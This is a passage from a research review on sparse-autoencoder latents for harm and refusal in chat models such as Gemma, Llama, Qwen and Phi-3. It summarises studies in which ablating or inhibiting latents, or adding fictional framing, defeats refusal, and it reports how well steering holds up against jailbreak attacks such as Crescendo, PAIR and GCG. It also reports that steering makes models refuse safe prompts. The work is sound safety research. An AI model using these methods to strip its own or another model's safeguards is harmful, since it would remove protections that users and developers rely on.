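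Another way to control for topic is to keep the prompt fixed and vary the reply. *SAFER* (2025) uses a dictionary for a reward model, which scores replies so that developers can train a chat model to give better ones. It compares pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that people preferred for safety and one they rejected, and selects the latents whose activations differ most. It then keeps only the latents that GPT-4o gives the top score of 5 for relevance to safety.

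Both replies answer the same prompt, so the difference must come from something other than the subject of the request, and it could be style. The safer reply to a harmful request will often be a short refusal and the rejected one a long set of instructions, so a latent for apologies or numbered lists could have a large difference. GPT-4o's rating should remove some of these latents, but GPT-4o might well rate a latent for apologies as relevant to safety.

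### Separating jailbreak framing from harmful content

Jailbreak prompts combine framing with a harmful request, so comparing them with ordinary harmless instructions mixes the two together. WildJailbreak, with its four combinations of harm and framing, allows a cleaner test. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be a latent's average activations:

| | Plain wording | Jailbreak framing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | $a$ | $b$ |
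| Harmless request | $c$ | $d$ |

The effects of harm and framing are then

$$\text{harm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a-c)+(b-d)\big], \qquad \text{framing} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(b-a)+(d-c)\big]$$

Three imaginary latents show how these numbers behave:

| Latent responds to | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Harm effect | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, however worded | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
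| Role-play, whatever its content | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful content inside a role-play | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last of these would be the most useful for spotting jailbreaks, since it doesn't activate on harmless role-plays or on plain harmful requests, which the model is likely to refuse anyway. Identifying it requires the averages in the table as well as the two effects, because a latent that adds 1 for harm and 1 for framing would have the same effect scores. The averages would differ because the additive latent would also activate on those two kinds of prompt.

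Habibi and colleagues had the right ingredients for this test, because their training set included prompts from all four cells. But their selection compared all harmful prompts with all harmless ones. By a rough estimate from the composition of the training set, about 51% of the harmful prompts in their 11,000 used jailbreak framing, compared with about 12% of the harmless ones. (This assumes that they sampled the training prompts evenly and that the prompts from other sources were plain.) The role-play latent in the table would therefore have had a difference of about

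$$2 \times (0.51 - 0.12) \approx 0.8$$

That is eight times the threshold. A latent that ignores harm completely would have entered the list of 25 harmful latents.

None of the 75 labels mentions jailbreaks or role-play, which is notable because a framing latent could pass so easily. One label refers to questions about fictional scenarios, but specifically about safety and escape. The closest to jailbreak framing may be a latent labelled as explanatory or argumentative framing. Its weight in the regression on harmful prompts was −2.86, one of the most negative, so it predicted compliance. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the model not reliably refusing harmful requests in that form. But ordinary prompts also ask the model to explain or argue for something, so the jailbreaks may have contributed nothing to this latent.

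The short training context of 96 tokens could explain why no clear framing latent appeared. Habibi and colleagues also read the latents on only a single token after the request, so they may have missed a framing latent that is active mainly on the opening of the role-play.

The latents for discrimination and stereotyping fired on the request about people with a genetic trait even though it was framed as a story, but the model still complied. The regression gave both latents negative weights because the model seldom refused prompts like this one. With only one example and no plain version of the same request for comparison, we can't tell whether the story form made any difference.

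The other experiments offer less evidence about framing latents. Anthropic added text on a harmful subject and did not mention jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues removed sensitive concepts from queries but kept the framing, so their test would reject a role-play latent that activated on both versions. O'Brien and colleagues included both plain and adversarial prompts in the mixture for Phi-3 Mini, but they aimed to steer refusal, not to count framing latents.

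Even a clear role-play latent would not show that jailbreak prompts add new latents, because web text is full of fiction, scripts and hypothetical questions, and a dictionary trained on it may already have a latent for each.

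## Can the same latents be found in dictionaries trained on web text?

Researchers have found latents for harm and refusal in several dictionaries trained on ordinary text, which is the best argument against adding harmful prompts to the training mixture. But in most of these dictionaries refusal depends on a set of latents, whereas the Qwen 1.5 dictionary trained on chat logs had a single latent that closely matched the refusal direction.

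All of these researchers used harmful prompts only to search a finished dictionary. A search identifies the relevant latents without changing them, and a few hundred prompts can be enough. If the search succeeds, the dictionary learned those latents without harmful prompts being deliberately added to its training data, but researchers still need such prompts to find the latents.

Most of the searches used Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Llama Scope was trained on SlimPajama, the web-text dataset, and Gemma Scope on Google's own pretraining text. Google's text is not public, so outsiders can't check how many harmful requests it contains. The main dictionaries in both collections were trained on base models.

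### From the refusal direction to 20 latents

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that cause refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries have roughly 65,000 latents per layer for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama, too many to test one by one, so the researchers kept only the ten at each layer whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. This left about 260 candidates in Gemma and 320 in Llama.

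They then ranked the candidates by attribution, which estimates how much each latent matters without changing the latents one at a time. They ran the model on a harmful prompt twice, once normally and once with the refusal direction removed. Let $z_j$ and $z'_j$ be a latent's activations in the two runs. Let $m$ be the probability that the reply begins with the first word of a compliant answer, minus the probability that it begins with "I", as most refusals do. The estimated effect is

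$$\text{effect}_j \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\,(z'_j - z_j)$$

Suppose a latent's activation falls from 4 to 1 between the runs, and each unit of decrease raises $m$ by 0.1. The latent's effect is then 0.3. Yeo and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations to make the estimate more accurate, and kept the 20 latents with the largest effects.

Both steps were necessary. Attribution alone often selected latents for creativity or programming syntax in Gemma, because it considers only the first word of the reply. Selecting latents only by their similarity to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Suppressing the 20 latents chosen by the combined method stopped refusals effectively in both models, but the researchers chose a separate set for each prompt and tested it on that prompt. The results show that the dictionaries contain latents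 that matter for refusal, but not that one fixed set of 20 would work on new requests.

### How harm latents lead to refusal

To separate harm from refusal, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for each of seven categories of harmful request, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the results for every category. They called these refusal latents and the rest harm latents. They then suppressed the harm latents and measured the effect on the refusal latents at the control tokens after the request, where these are most active.

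| Effect | Latents suppressed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the refusal latents' activation | Harm | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in the refusal latents' activation | Random | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of "I" | Harm | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in the probability of "I" | Random | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm latents, so this is good evidence that harm latents help to activate refusal latents. The division between the two groups is less certain, because a latent for harm in general could appear in all seven categories and count as a refusal latent. The labels don't reliably separate the two, since one of Llama's refusal latents has a label about advertising and promotional content.

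Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge that a set of 20 latents may leave out relevant ones, and that the search depends on the quality of the refusal direction it starts from. Their latents had the least influence on requests about adult content and child abuse, perhaps because those requests are so extreme.

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, started from harmless prompts instead. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, well before layer 15, where they measured the refusal direction. For each latent, they estimated how much a small increase at layer 5 would raise the projection onto the refusal direction:

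$$s_j = \sum_i g_i \cdot d_j, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial (\hat{r} \cdot x^{(15)}_{\text{last}})}{\partial x^{(5)}_i}$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. A latent can score highly even if it is inactive on the prompt, so the method can find concepts that would cause a refusal if the model detected them.

Lee and colleagues tested three harmless questions the model normally answers, about hugging someone, running a laboratory experiment with bacteria and getting paid by a client. The highest-scoring latents included ones for sexual content, infectious disease and scams. Adding one of these latents to the prompt's activations made the model refuse, usually mentioning the latent's subject. With the infectious disease latent, for example, the model cited a potentially dangerous pathogen as its reason for refusing. Latents for greetings and social gestures had strongly negative scores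 on the hugging prompt.

These latents appear to represent talk of harm, which the chat model seems to turn into a refusal when it appears in a request. If so, a dictionary may not need harmful requests to learn latents for common categories such as fraud. This may not hold for rare subjects, since a latent for infectious disease is much less specific than the pathogen-modification latent that Anthropic obtained after adding bioweapons text.

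The experiment was small, the researchers wrote its three prompts to be close to the border between compliance and refusal, and they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. A reader of the post pointed out that a model's refusal may be determined before it generates a justification, so the wording of a refusal is weak evidence about its cause.

### What happens to base-model latents after chat training

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, propose that chat training mostly changes when existing latents activate, rather than creating new ones. To test this, they trained TopK dictionaries on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents and was trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama.

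The dictionaries transferred well. Switching the test text from SlimPajama to chat logs increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen dictionaries got hardly any worse, which the researchers attribute to how much conversation Qwen's pretraining data contains. If Qwen 1.5's pretraining data was similar, this could help explain why even its base model had something close to a refusal direction.

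To check whether dictionaries transfer well simply because a base model and its chat version have nearly identical activations, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of web-text tokens. On these tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation had only 30–70% as much error as substituting the base model's activation. The same dictionary could describe both models, but the latents active in the two overlapped by only 10–50%.

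For refusal, they used Gemma 2 2B and ranked the latents by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They made one ranking from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's, then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from the top latents in each.

| Latents used | Cosine similarity, chat-model ranking | Cosine similarity, base-model ranking |
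|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same in both rankings. Adding the direction rebuilt from the chat model's 64 latents made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the direction rebuilt from the base model's latents. Ablating the direction rebuilt from the chat model's latents reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as did ablating the true refusal direction.

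This is strong evidence that latents learned from web text can take part in refusal. It is weaker evidence that chat training creates nothing new, because a cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. It also suggests that a set of latents can pass an ablation test, and so control refusal, without representing it accurately. If an activation pointed exactly along the refusal direction, ablating a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 would remove only $0.51^2$, or 26%, of its projection onto the refusal direction at that layer. Yet the model stopped refusing almost as if the whole direction had been removed.

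### What jailbreaks do to these latents

Dictionaries trained without added jailbreaks can also show some effects of jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues took WildJailbreak prompts that disguised harmful content and had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the harm obvious. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the obvious version, and measured how much less active the latents were on the disguised version.

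| Jailbreak | Latents | Fall in Gemma 2 2B | Fall in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Refusal | 73% | 40% |
| Successful | Harm | 49% | 10% |
| Failed | Refusal | 18% | 10% |
| Failed | Harm | 30% | 5% |

The Llama results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In Gemma, the harm latents also became much less active. This may be because the disguised prompts replace harmful verbs with milder ones, and latents often respond to particular words.

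A second test avoided this problem by leaving the request unchanged and adding a phrase that framed it as, for example, fiction or satire. This reduced the refusal latents' activation by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, compared with about 50% in both when the harm latents were suppressed directly. The test showed that framing affects refusal latents but did not identify a latent for the framing itself.

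Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, suggest how framing might have this effect. They studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. In their account, fictional framing activates latents for stories, and these inhibit the latents that lead to refusal. They measured the total inhibition on latent $f$ for a prompt $P$ as

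$$\gamma_f(P) = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\,\bar{a}_s(P)$$

where the sum includes only active latents with a negative influence $w_{s \to f}$ on $f$, and $\bar{a}_s$ is the average activation of latent $s$.

To find latents that matter for refusal, researchers ran 86,157 WildJailbreak prompts through each of five models and chose 50 candidates per model. Switching off a single candidate turned at least one refusal into compliance in 78–100% of cases. One changed refusal is weak evidence of influence, but the most influential latent in each model changed 54–83% of the refusals tested. The researchers tested each latent only on prompts where it was active, so these figures do not mean that one latent controls most refusals.

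They then used an automated method to rewrite refused requests until three of the chat models complied. Of the 30 latents they report for these models, 20 became less active on the jailbreaks, and inhibition increased for 19 of those 20. The largest change was in Qwen3 1.7B, where one latent's activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9 while the inhibition on it quadrupled. Strengthening the inhibiting latents without changing the prompt made the models comply with up to 29% of requests they had refused, compared with 5% for random latents. Restoring a single inhibited latent rarely made a model refuse again, which suggests that refusal depends on several latents.

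If Swain and Dutta are right about stories, a web-text dictionary may already have many of the relevant latents. But we can't tell from the total inhibition whether the latents responsible represent stories, hypotheticals or something else. The Gemma 2 2B transcoders come from Gemma Scope, but the others come from different releases, and we would need to check their training data before counting them as web-text dictionaries. The Gemma model was also a base model that refused only 23% of the prompts, and its refusals may have been easy to disrupt.

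A more direct way to search for framing is to compare the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to select latents from public dictionaries not trained specifically for jailbreaks. Their main method requires the original request to appear word for word inside the jailbreak, but their defence still did better than the alternatives on attacks that rewrite the whole request.

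General-purpose dictionaries therefore contain latents that are useful against jailbreaks, though a latent chosen this way might represent the jailbreak's framing, the harm, or the refusal that the framing weakens. Assogba and colleagues suggest training dictionaries for the task as future work, so it is still unknown whether adding jailbreaks to the training data would give better latents.

### One latent or many?

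In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report the largest sets of latents. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they gathered latents close to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability of "I". Across all the prompts, this left 2,538 different latents in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Ablating the latents selected for each prompt made Gemma comply with 33% of the prompts and Llama with 70%. Ablating the same number of random active latents made Gemma comply with five prompts and Llama with none.

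Many of the selected latents that helped the model refuse a prompt were inactive on it until the researchers ablated other latents. They apparently act as backups. When the researchers left these latents out of the ablation, Gemma complied with about 103 prompts instead of 284, and Llama with about 372 instead of 603. Ablating one latent at a time could easily miss this redundancy and make a latent that contributes to refusal seem unrelated to it.

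Most of the latents had labels about punctuation or programming, and only some had labels about harm. The labels came from general text, so they may not describe what the latents do in a chat. For a sample of the Llama latents, human annotators chose harm categories based on each latent's label and the passages that activated it most strongly. Only 13.42% of their choices matched the categories of the prompts that activated the latents. These latents may control refusal, but an engineer would have trouble finding them by their labels.

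The clearest example of a single refusal latent comes from He and colleagues, who trained dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They ran one harmful request and its refusal through each model, kept the latents active on at least five tokens of the refusal, and tried each to find the one that most increased refusals. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, steering with that latent raised the refusal rate from 59.5% to 76% in the 1.7B model and from 68.5% to 95% in the 4B model. It also raised the 4B model's refusal rate on the safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%.

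A dictionary trained only on educational web pages can have one latent that increases refusals. But He et al. found this latent using the text of a refusal, and they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The latent might therefore represent apologetic wording, which is common on the web, rather than the decision to refuse. They do not report how closely its direction matches the refusal direction or whether it activates before the reply begins.

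| Search | Model | Latents per layer | How the researchers chose latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | About 65,000 and 32,000 | Similarity to the refusal direction, then attribution | 20 per prompt |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | About 16,000 | Effect on the refusal direction | Single harm latents that cause refusal |
| Galichin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | Difference in activation | 32 to 64 |
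| Prakash and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Various | Similarity, then pruning | 2,538 and 110 across all prompts |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 16,000 to 65,000 | Activity during one refusal, then steering | One |

Most of these results agree with the Qwen 1.5 comparison, in which the Pile dictionary spread refusal over many latents and had one latent for harm in general, much like the ones Lee and colleagues found. Yeo and colleagues' refusal latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.23 to the refusal direction. The studies seem to disagree mainly because they used different tests. Adding one harm latent can trigger a refusal, but rebuilding the refusal direction or reliably stopping refusals usually takes many.

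Dictionary width does not seem to explain the difference. Galichin and colleagues' dictionary was twice as wide as the Pile dictionary and was trained on five times as much text, but refusal was still spread over many latents, though a much wider dictionary might do better. The effect of model size is also unclear. Prakash and colleagues found far fewer latents in Llama than in the smaller Gemma, but they searched more of Gemma's latents, and Gemma Scope and Llama Scope use different dictionary designs.

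Yeo and colleagues also tested whether more chat data helps by fine-tuning Gemma Scope dictionaries for five layers on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed refusal directions rose from 0.86 to 0.98. This reduces the smallest possible relative error from 26% to 4%, though they call the improvement slight. On replies to ordinary instructions, replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions increased the prediction loss by 74–85% less than before fine-tuning. Performance on the Pile also improved slightly in four of the five layers, so fine-tuning did not make the dictionaries noticeably worse on web text.

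The fine-tuned dictionaries were trained on new text and probably also on the chat model's activations instead of the base model's, so either change could explain the gain. The cosine similarity also measures the whole reconstruction, so it does not show whether fine-tuning concentrated refusal in a single latent or only made many latents more accurate.

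## Can the latents be used to steer refusal?

Clamping a refusal latent can make a chat model refuse far more harmful requests, but in a detailed test by O'Brien and colleagues, it also made the model refuse many harmless requests and do worse on exam questions. Most of the experiments described so far, including the ablation test on the Qwen dictionaries, weakened refusal to test whether a latent affected it. O'Brien and colleagues instead wanted to make Phi-3 Mini safer without retraining it.

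### Finding the latents

"Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders" describes TopK dictionaries trained at six layers of Phi-3 Mini, each with 24,576 latents and 32 active per token. The steering experiments used the layer 6 dictionary because its training loss was far lower than the others'. A low loss means accurate reconstruction on average, but it doesn't show that refusal is easiest to steer at that layer.

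To find candidates, they gave the model one plainly harmful request and kept the 52 latents that activated on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each latent to 12 while the model answered 250 prompts from WildGuardMix's test split. Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the unsafe ones. Only 13 of the 52 latents raised that rate, and only eight by more than six percentage points. Latent 22373 raised it to 97% and latent 20528 to 84%. Most latents that are active during a refusal therefore do little to cause one, but even this small dictionary has several that make refusal more likely.

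### The cost of more refusals

The full tests used unsafe and safe prompts from WildGuardMix, many with jailbreak framing, and XSTest's safe prompts, which only sound dangerous. The researchers checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores about 25%, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

They also tried two methods that don't need a dictionary. One was a system prompt telling the model to avoid harmful content and to refuse users who keep pressing. The other, attention steering, makes some of the model's attention heads give that prompt more weight.

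| Method | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Latent 22373 clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Latent 22373 clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Latent 20528 clamped to 12 | 79.10% | 19.47% | 34.40% | 57.51% | 76.88% |
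| Both latents clamped to 12 | 98.81% | 90.26% | 69.60% | 25.97% | 8.34% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Attention steering | 91.60% | 56.40% | 71.50% | 56.30% | 69.10% |

Raising the clamp on latent 22373 from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate by about 5 points on unsafe WildGuard prompts and by 28 points on safe ones. At 10, refusals had already risen slightly more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. Clamping this latent seems to make the model more likely to refuse any request, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

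Steering with latent 20528 gives a better balance. The model refused about 10 points more of the unsafe WildGuard prompts than it did with the system prompt, and nearly the same share of safe ones, but its MMLU score fell by about 10 points. The system prompt lowered scores on either exam by almost nothing, which makes it a strong option for a developer who cares about general ability. Attention steering did worse than clamping latent 22373 to 10, because it increased refusals of unsafe prompts by about the same amount but caused many more refusals of safe ones.

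### Attacks that adapt

Real attackers can try more than one prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues tested steering against Crescendo, an attack in which another language model begins with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful goal over up to ten turns. They ran 90 to 110 conversations for each of five goals. The attack's average success rate fell from 55.92% without steering to 42.74% with latent 22373 clamped to 10 and 32.58% with it clamped to 12. The system prompt did slightly better, at 29.36%.

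These averages are less reliable than they look. The researchers also measured the system prompt as a baseline for attention steering, and the attack succeeded 71.2% of the time, although the single-turn refusal rates were identical in both measurements. They attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as a judge. The two success rates for the system prompt differ by 42 points, while the stronger clamp lowered the success rate by only 23 points compared with no steering, so the experiment can't show whether clamping or a system prompt works better against this attack.

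In another attack, PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful prompt until it works. Clamping latent 22373 to 4 reduced the average success rate only slightly, from 91.44% to 86.88%. Clamping it to 12 reduced the rate to 10.01% but also halved the MMLU score.

The most encouraging result came from clamping both latents at low values under the GCG attack, which automatically searches for a string of text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing.

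| Clamp on both latents | Success of strings found using Phi-3 Mini | Success of strings found using other models | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.75% | 25.90% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| 4 | 13.00% | 6.90% | 65.79% | 84.46% |
| 5 | 8.00% | 4.05% | 64.22% | 83.70% |
| 6 | 3.25% | 1.50% | 61.67% | 81.65% |

A clamp of 4 prevented about three quarters of the successful attacks and lowered the MMLU score by 3 points. The researchers suggest that GCG works by suppressing refusal latents, in which case a small clamp could be enough to keep them active. However, they found the GCG strings using unsteered models, and an attacker who could search against the steered model might find strings that still work. The researchers also don't report how often the model refused safe prompts at these settings, so the full effect on usefulness is unknown.

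### Why the exam scores fall

Steering lowered the model's MMLU accuracy in every subject, including ones with nothing sensitive in them. The largest drop was in high-school world history, from 81% to 27%, which is close to guessing. The smallest was in college mathematics, from 35% to 30%, where accuracy was already low before steering. Refusals don't explain the drop, because the researchers found none in the steered model's answers. It chose option C far more often than any other.

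The remaining explanation for the lower benchmark scores is the clamp, which alters every token of a history question as well as those of a harmful request. The dictionary's reconstruction errors don't explain the drop, because the model scored 66.46% on MMLU and 85.67% on GSM8K when O'Brien and colleagues ran it on reconstructions without clamping anything.

They tried to avoid this by multiplying the encoder's value for latent 22373, hoping to amplify the latent only where it was already present. With a factor of 100, MMLU accuracy held at 67.73%, but refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose to 32.80% while refusals of unsafe ones stayed at 90.50%. With a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy fell to 1.80%, far below guessing, presumably because the model seldom gave a valid answer. The encoder evidently assigns the latent small values on ordinary text, and multiplying them by a large enough factor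 steers the model strongly there too.

As a control, the researchers clamped latent 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy. When a user asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model discussed Kant. Clamping this latent also lowered exam accuracy, sometimes by more than clamping the refusal latent did. This suggests that clamping in general causes the damage, rather than a special link between refusal and ability.

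One control latent is limited evidence, though, and this one also came from the model's refusal. In the search over 250 prompts, clamping it raised the refusal rate on safe prompts from about 6% to 30%, perhaps because the classifier counted evasive essays as refusals. Exam scores for the other 49 candidates, most of which barely affected refusal, would be a better test.

Steering only on prompts judged unsafe avoids most of the damage. In one version, the researchers clamped latent 22373 to 12 only if a classifier judged the prompt unsafe. The model then refused 85.90% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.10% of safe ones, and scored 66.19% on MMLU. But most of this improvement comes from the classifier. A developer who has one could refuse every prompt it flags, which would block at least as many unsafe prompts without a sparse autoencoder.

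### A milder trade-off in Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same training and search procedure. The better of the two latents they found gave these results on WildGuard and the exams:

| Clamp | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
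| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% |
| 4.0 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 40.04% | 0.38% |

(At a clamp of 2.5, refusals of safe XSTest prompts stayed at 8.00%. The paper's shorter summary gives 60.65%, apparently the GSM8K score copied into the wrong column.)

The researchers describe this as the same trade-off they saw in Phi-3 Mini, which is true at high clamps. But at a clamp of 1.5, refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 13 points, while refusals of safe prompts rose by about 4 and MMLU fell by 2, which many developers might accept. The useful range is narrow, since accuracy on maths problems collapsed between clamps of 2.5 and 3. The other latent did worse. At 2.5 it produced slightly fewer refusals of unsafe prompts, and GSM8K accuracy had already fallen to 38.89%.

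### Can better latents reduce the side effects?

If two latents that both increase refusal can differ this much in their side effects, it would help to know which one to choose before steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 latents in each of four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The reasoning starts from a simple approximation. Suppose that a latent $k$ in a later layer has activation $\phi_k(x)$. Adding $\alpha d_j$ to the earlier activation $x$ changes it by about

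$$\Delta \phi_k \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_k(x) \cdot d_j$$

Steering one latent therefore disturbs every later latent that is sensitive to the same direction. Duan measured this disturbance by counting how many later latents changed by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the change in the model's output. A second measure was whether steering had a consistent effect across passages:

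$$S_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\big(\Delta \ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta \ell}\big)\right|$$

Here $\Delta \ell_i$ is the change in the model's next-token scores on passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta \ell}$ is the average change. A latent whose effect always points along the same line scores 1.

Duan fitted a regression to properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a latent's direction is to other latents' directions and how strongly it points towards particular output tokens. In Llama, the predicted number of disturbed latents had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measured number. Latents predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later latents per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy, but their effects were no more consistent. In GPT-2 small, the group predicted to be clean did better on both measures. The most useful predictor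 varied from model to model, so a developer would have to refit the regression for each dictionary.

This could become a way to narrow a list of refusal latents with little effort, but Duan tested only Wikipedia text and did not measure refusal or exam accuracy. The steering was also weak. In GPT-2 small, steering with the cleaner latents disturbed fewer other latents, but this advantage faded when Duan doubled the steering strength. Refusal steering may need to be stronger than that.

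Morise chose a combination of latents instead of looking for a single clean one. The method begins with how often each latent activates on unsafe and safe responses. If latent $j$ activates on a fraction $p_j$ of one set and $q_j$ of the other, the difference between the sets is

$$D_j = H\!\left(\frac{p_j+q_j}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_j) + H(q_j)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is how much information, in bits, knowing whether the latent is on gives about which set a response came from. A latent with $p_j = 0.1$ and $q_j = 0.5$ gives about 0.15 bits, and one with equal rates gives none. Morise summed these values over all latents and looked for the steering vector that moves the model's activations most quickly from the unsafe pattern towards the safe one.

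Adding one latent's direction changes what the encoder computes for the others, so a latent can be useful even if it is equally common in both sets. Of the ten latents that contributed most, only four clearly concerned safety, refusal or compliance, and three of the other six activated on phrases that limit the scope of an answer.

Morise tested the ten latents on 100 jailbreak prompts and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 5 on 11 aspects of safety. The method had the highest overall score of those compared, but the differences were small. Average harmlessness ranged from 4.47 to 4.86 across all conditions, including no steering, so Llama's replies were already fairly safe by this measure. Steering did not reduce fluency. Morise did not test it on harmless requests or exams, where O'Brien and colleagues saw the largest side effects.

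### Did the jailbreaks in the training text help?

None of these results shows that including jailbreaks in the training mixture improved steering. About 2% of the examples in O'Brien and colleagues' mixture came from jailbreak and safety collections, but they did not test steering with a dictionary trained without those examples. On the jailbreak task, Morise also did not compare the safety dictionary with one trained without safety text.

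Adding these prompts to the training data could improve steering by clamping only if it gave the latent a better direction or produced a useful latent that would otherwise be missing. Recognising jailbreaks more reliably would not help, because clamping does not depend on whether the latent would have activated.

The WildGuard test prompts also resemble the training data, because the training mixture included WildGuardMix's training split. The researchers used the test split both to choose latents and to measure their effect, but this probably made little difference, since latent 22373 gave 97% on the sample and 96% on the full set. The shared style of the two splits is harder to rule out as an influence on the results. XSTest was not in the mixture, but Phi-3 Mini already refused 90.50% of its unsafe prompts, which left little room for improvement.

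Dictionaries trained without added jailbreaks can also steer refusal, as He and colleagues showed with Qwen3. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* offers a closer comparison, because it used Phi-3 Mini. Its dictionaries were trained on about 150 million tokens of synthetic instructions or text generated by the model, which was mostly maths problems and programming tasks.

The researchers took an existing refusal direction for the model and rebuilt it from two latents at layer 16. The passages that most activated one latent contained obscene material, while the other seemed to respond more to apologies. To test the rebuilt direction's causal effect, they ablated it while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. This reduced refusals more than ablating the original direction did, and it did not lower the model's MMLU score.

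They doubt that the result is robust. They had derived the original direction indirectly, so it may have been easy to beat, and the outcome depended on how many latents they used. More generally, *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* warns that steering vectors are unlike the activations a dictionary learns from, and that they can have meaningful negative components along a latent's direction, which an encoder that sets negative values to zero can't represent.

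This worry is smaller for the two latents in Phi-3 Mini, because a second method found the same pair. The researchers encoded ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted the average latent activations. This method avoids passing a steering vector through the encoder and allows negative differences. So a dictionary can probably learn latents that influence Phi-3 Mini's refusals without jailbreaks added to its training data. It is unknown whether clamping these latents would have fewer side effects than clamping latent 22373, because the two projects steered in opposite directions, at different layers and with different dictionary designs.

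## Do the latents detect harmful requests better than a linear probe?

Latents usually don't detect harmful requests better than a linear probe. In the most direct test, a linear probe on a model's raw activations recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, even inside unfamiliar jailbreaks, and probes on dictionary latents did worse. But in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, latents had a small advantage on some test sets, and oversampling biology text improved the latents' results.

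Detection tests the effect of the training text better than clamping does, because a detector depends entirely on when its latents activate. If harmful prompts in the training mixture make latents respond more reliably to harmful requests, detection scores should rise.

### Why test on unfamiliar jailbreaks?

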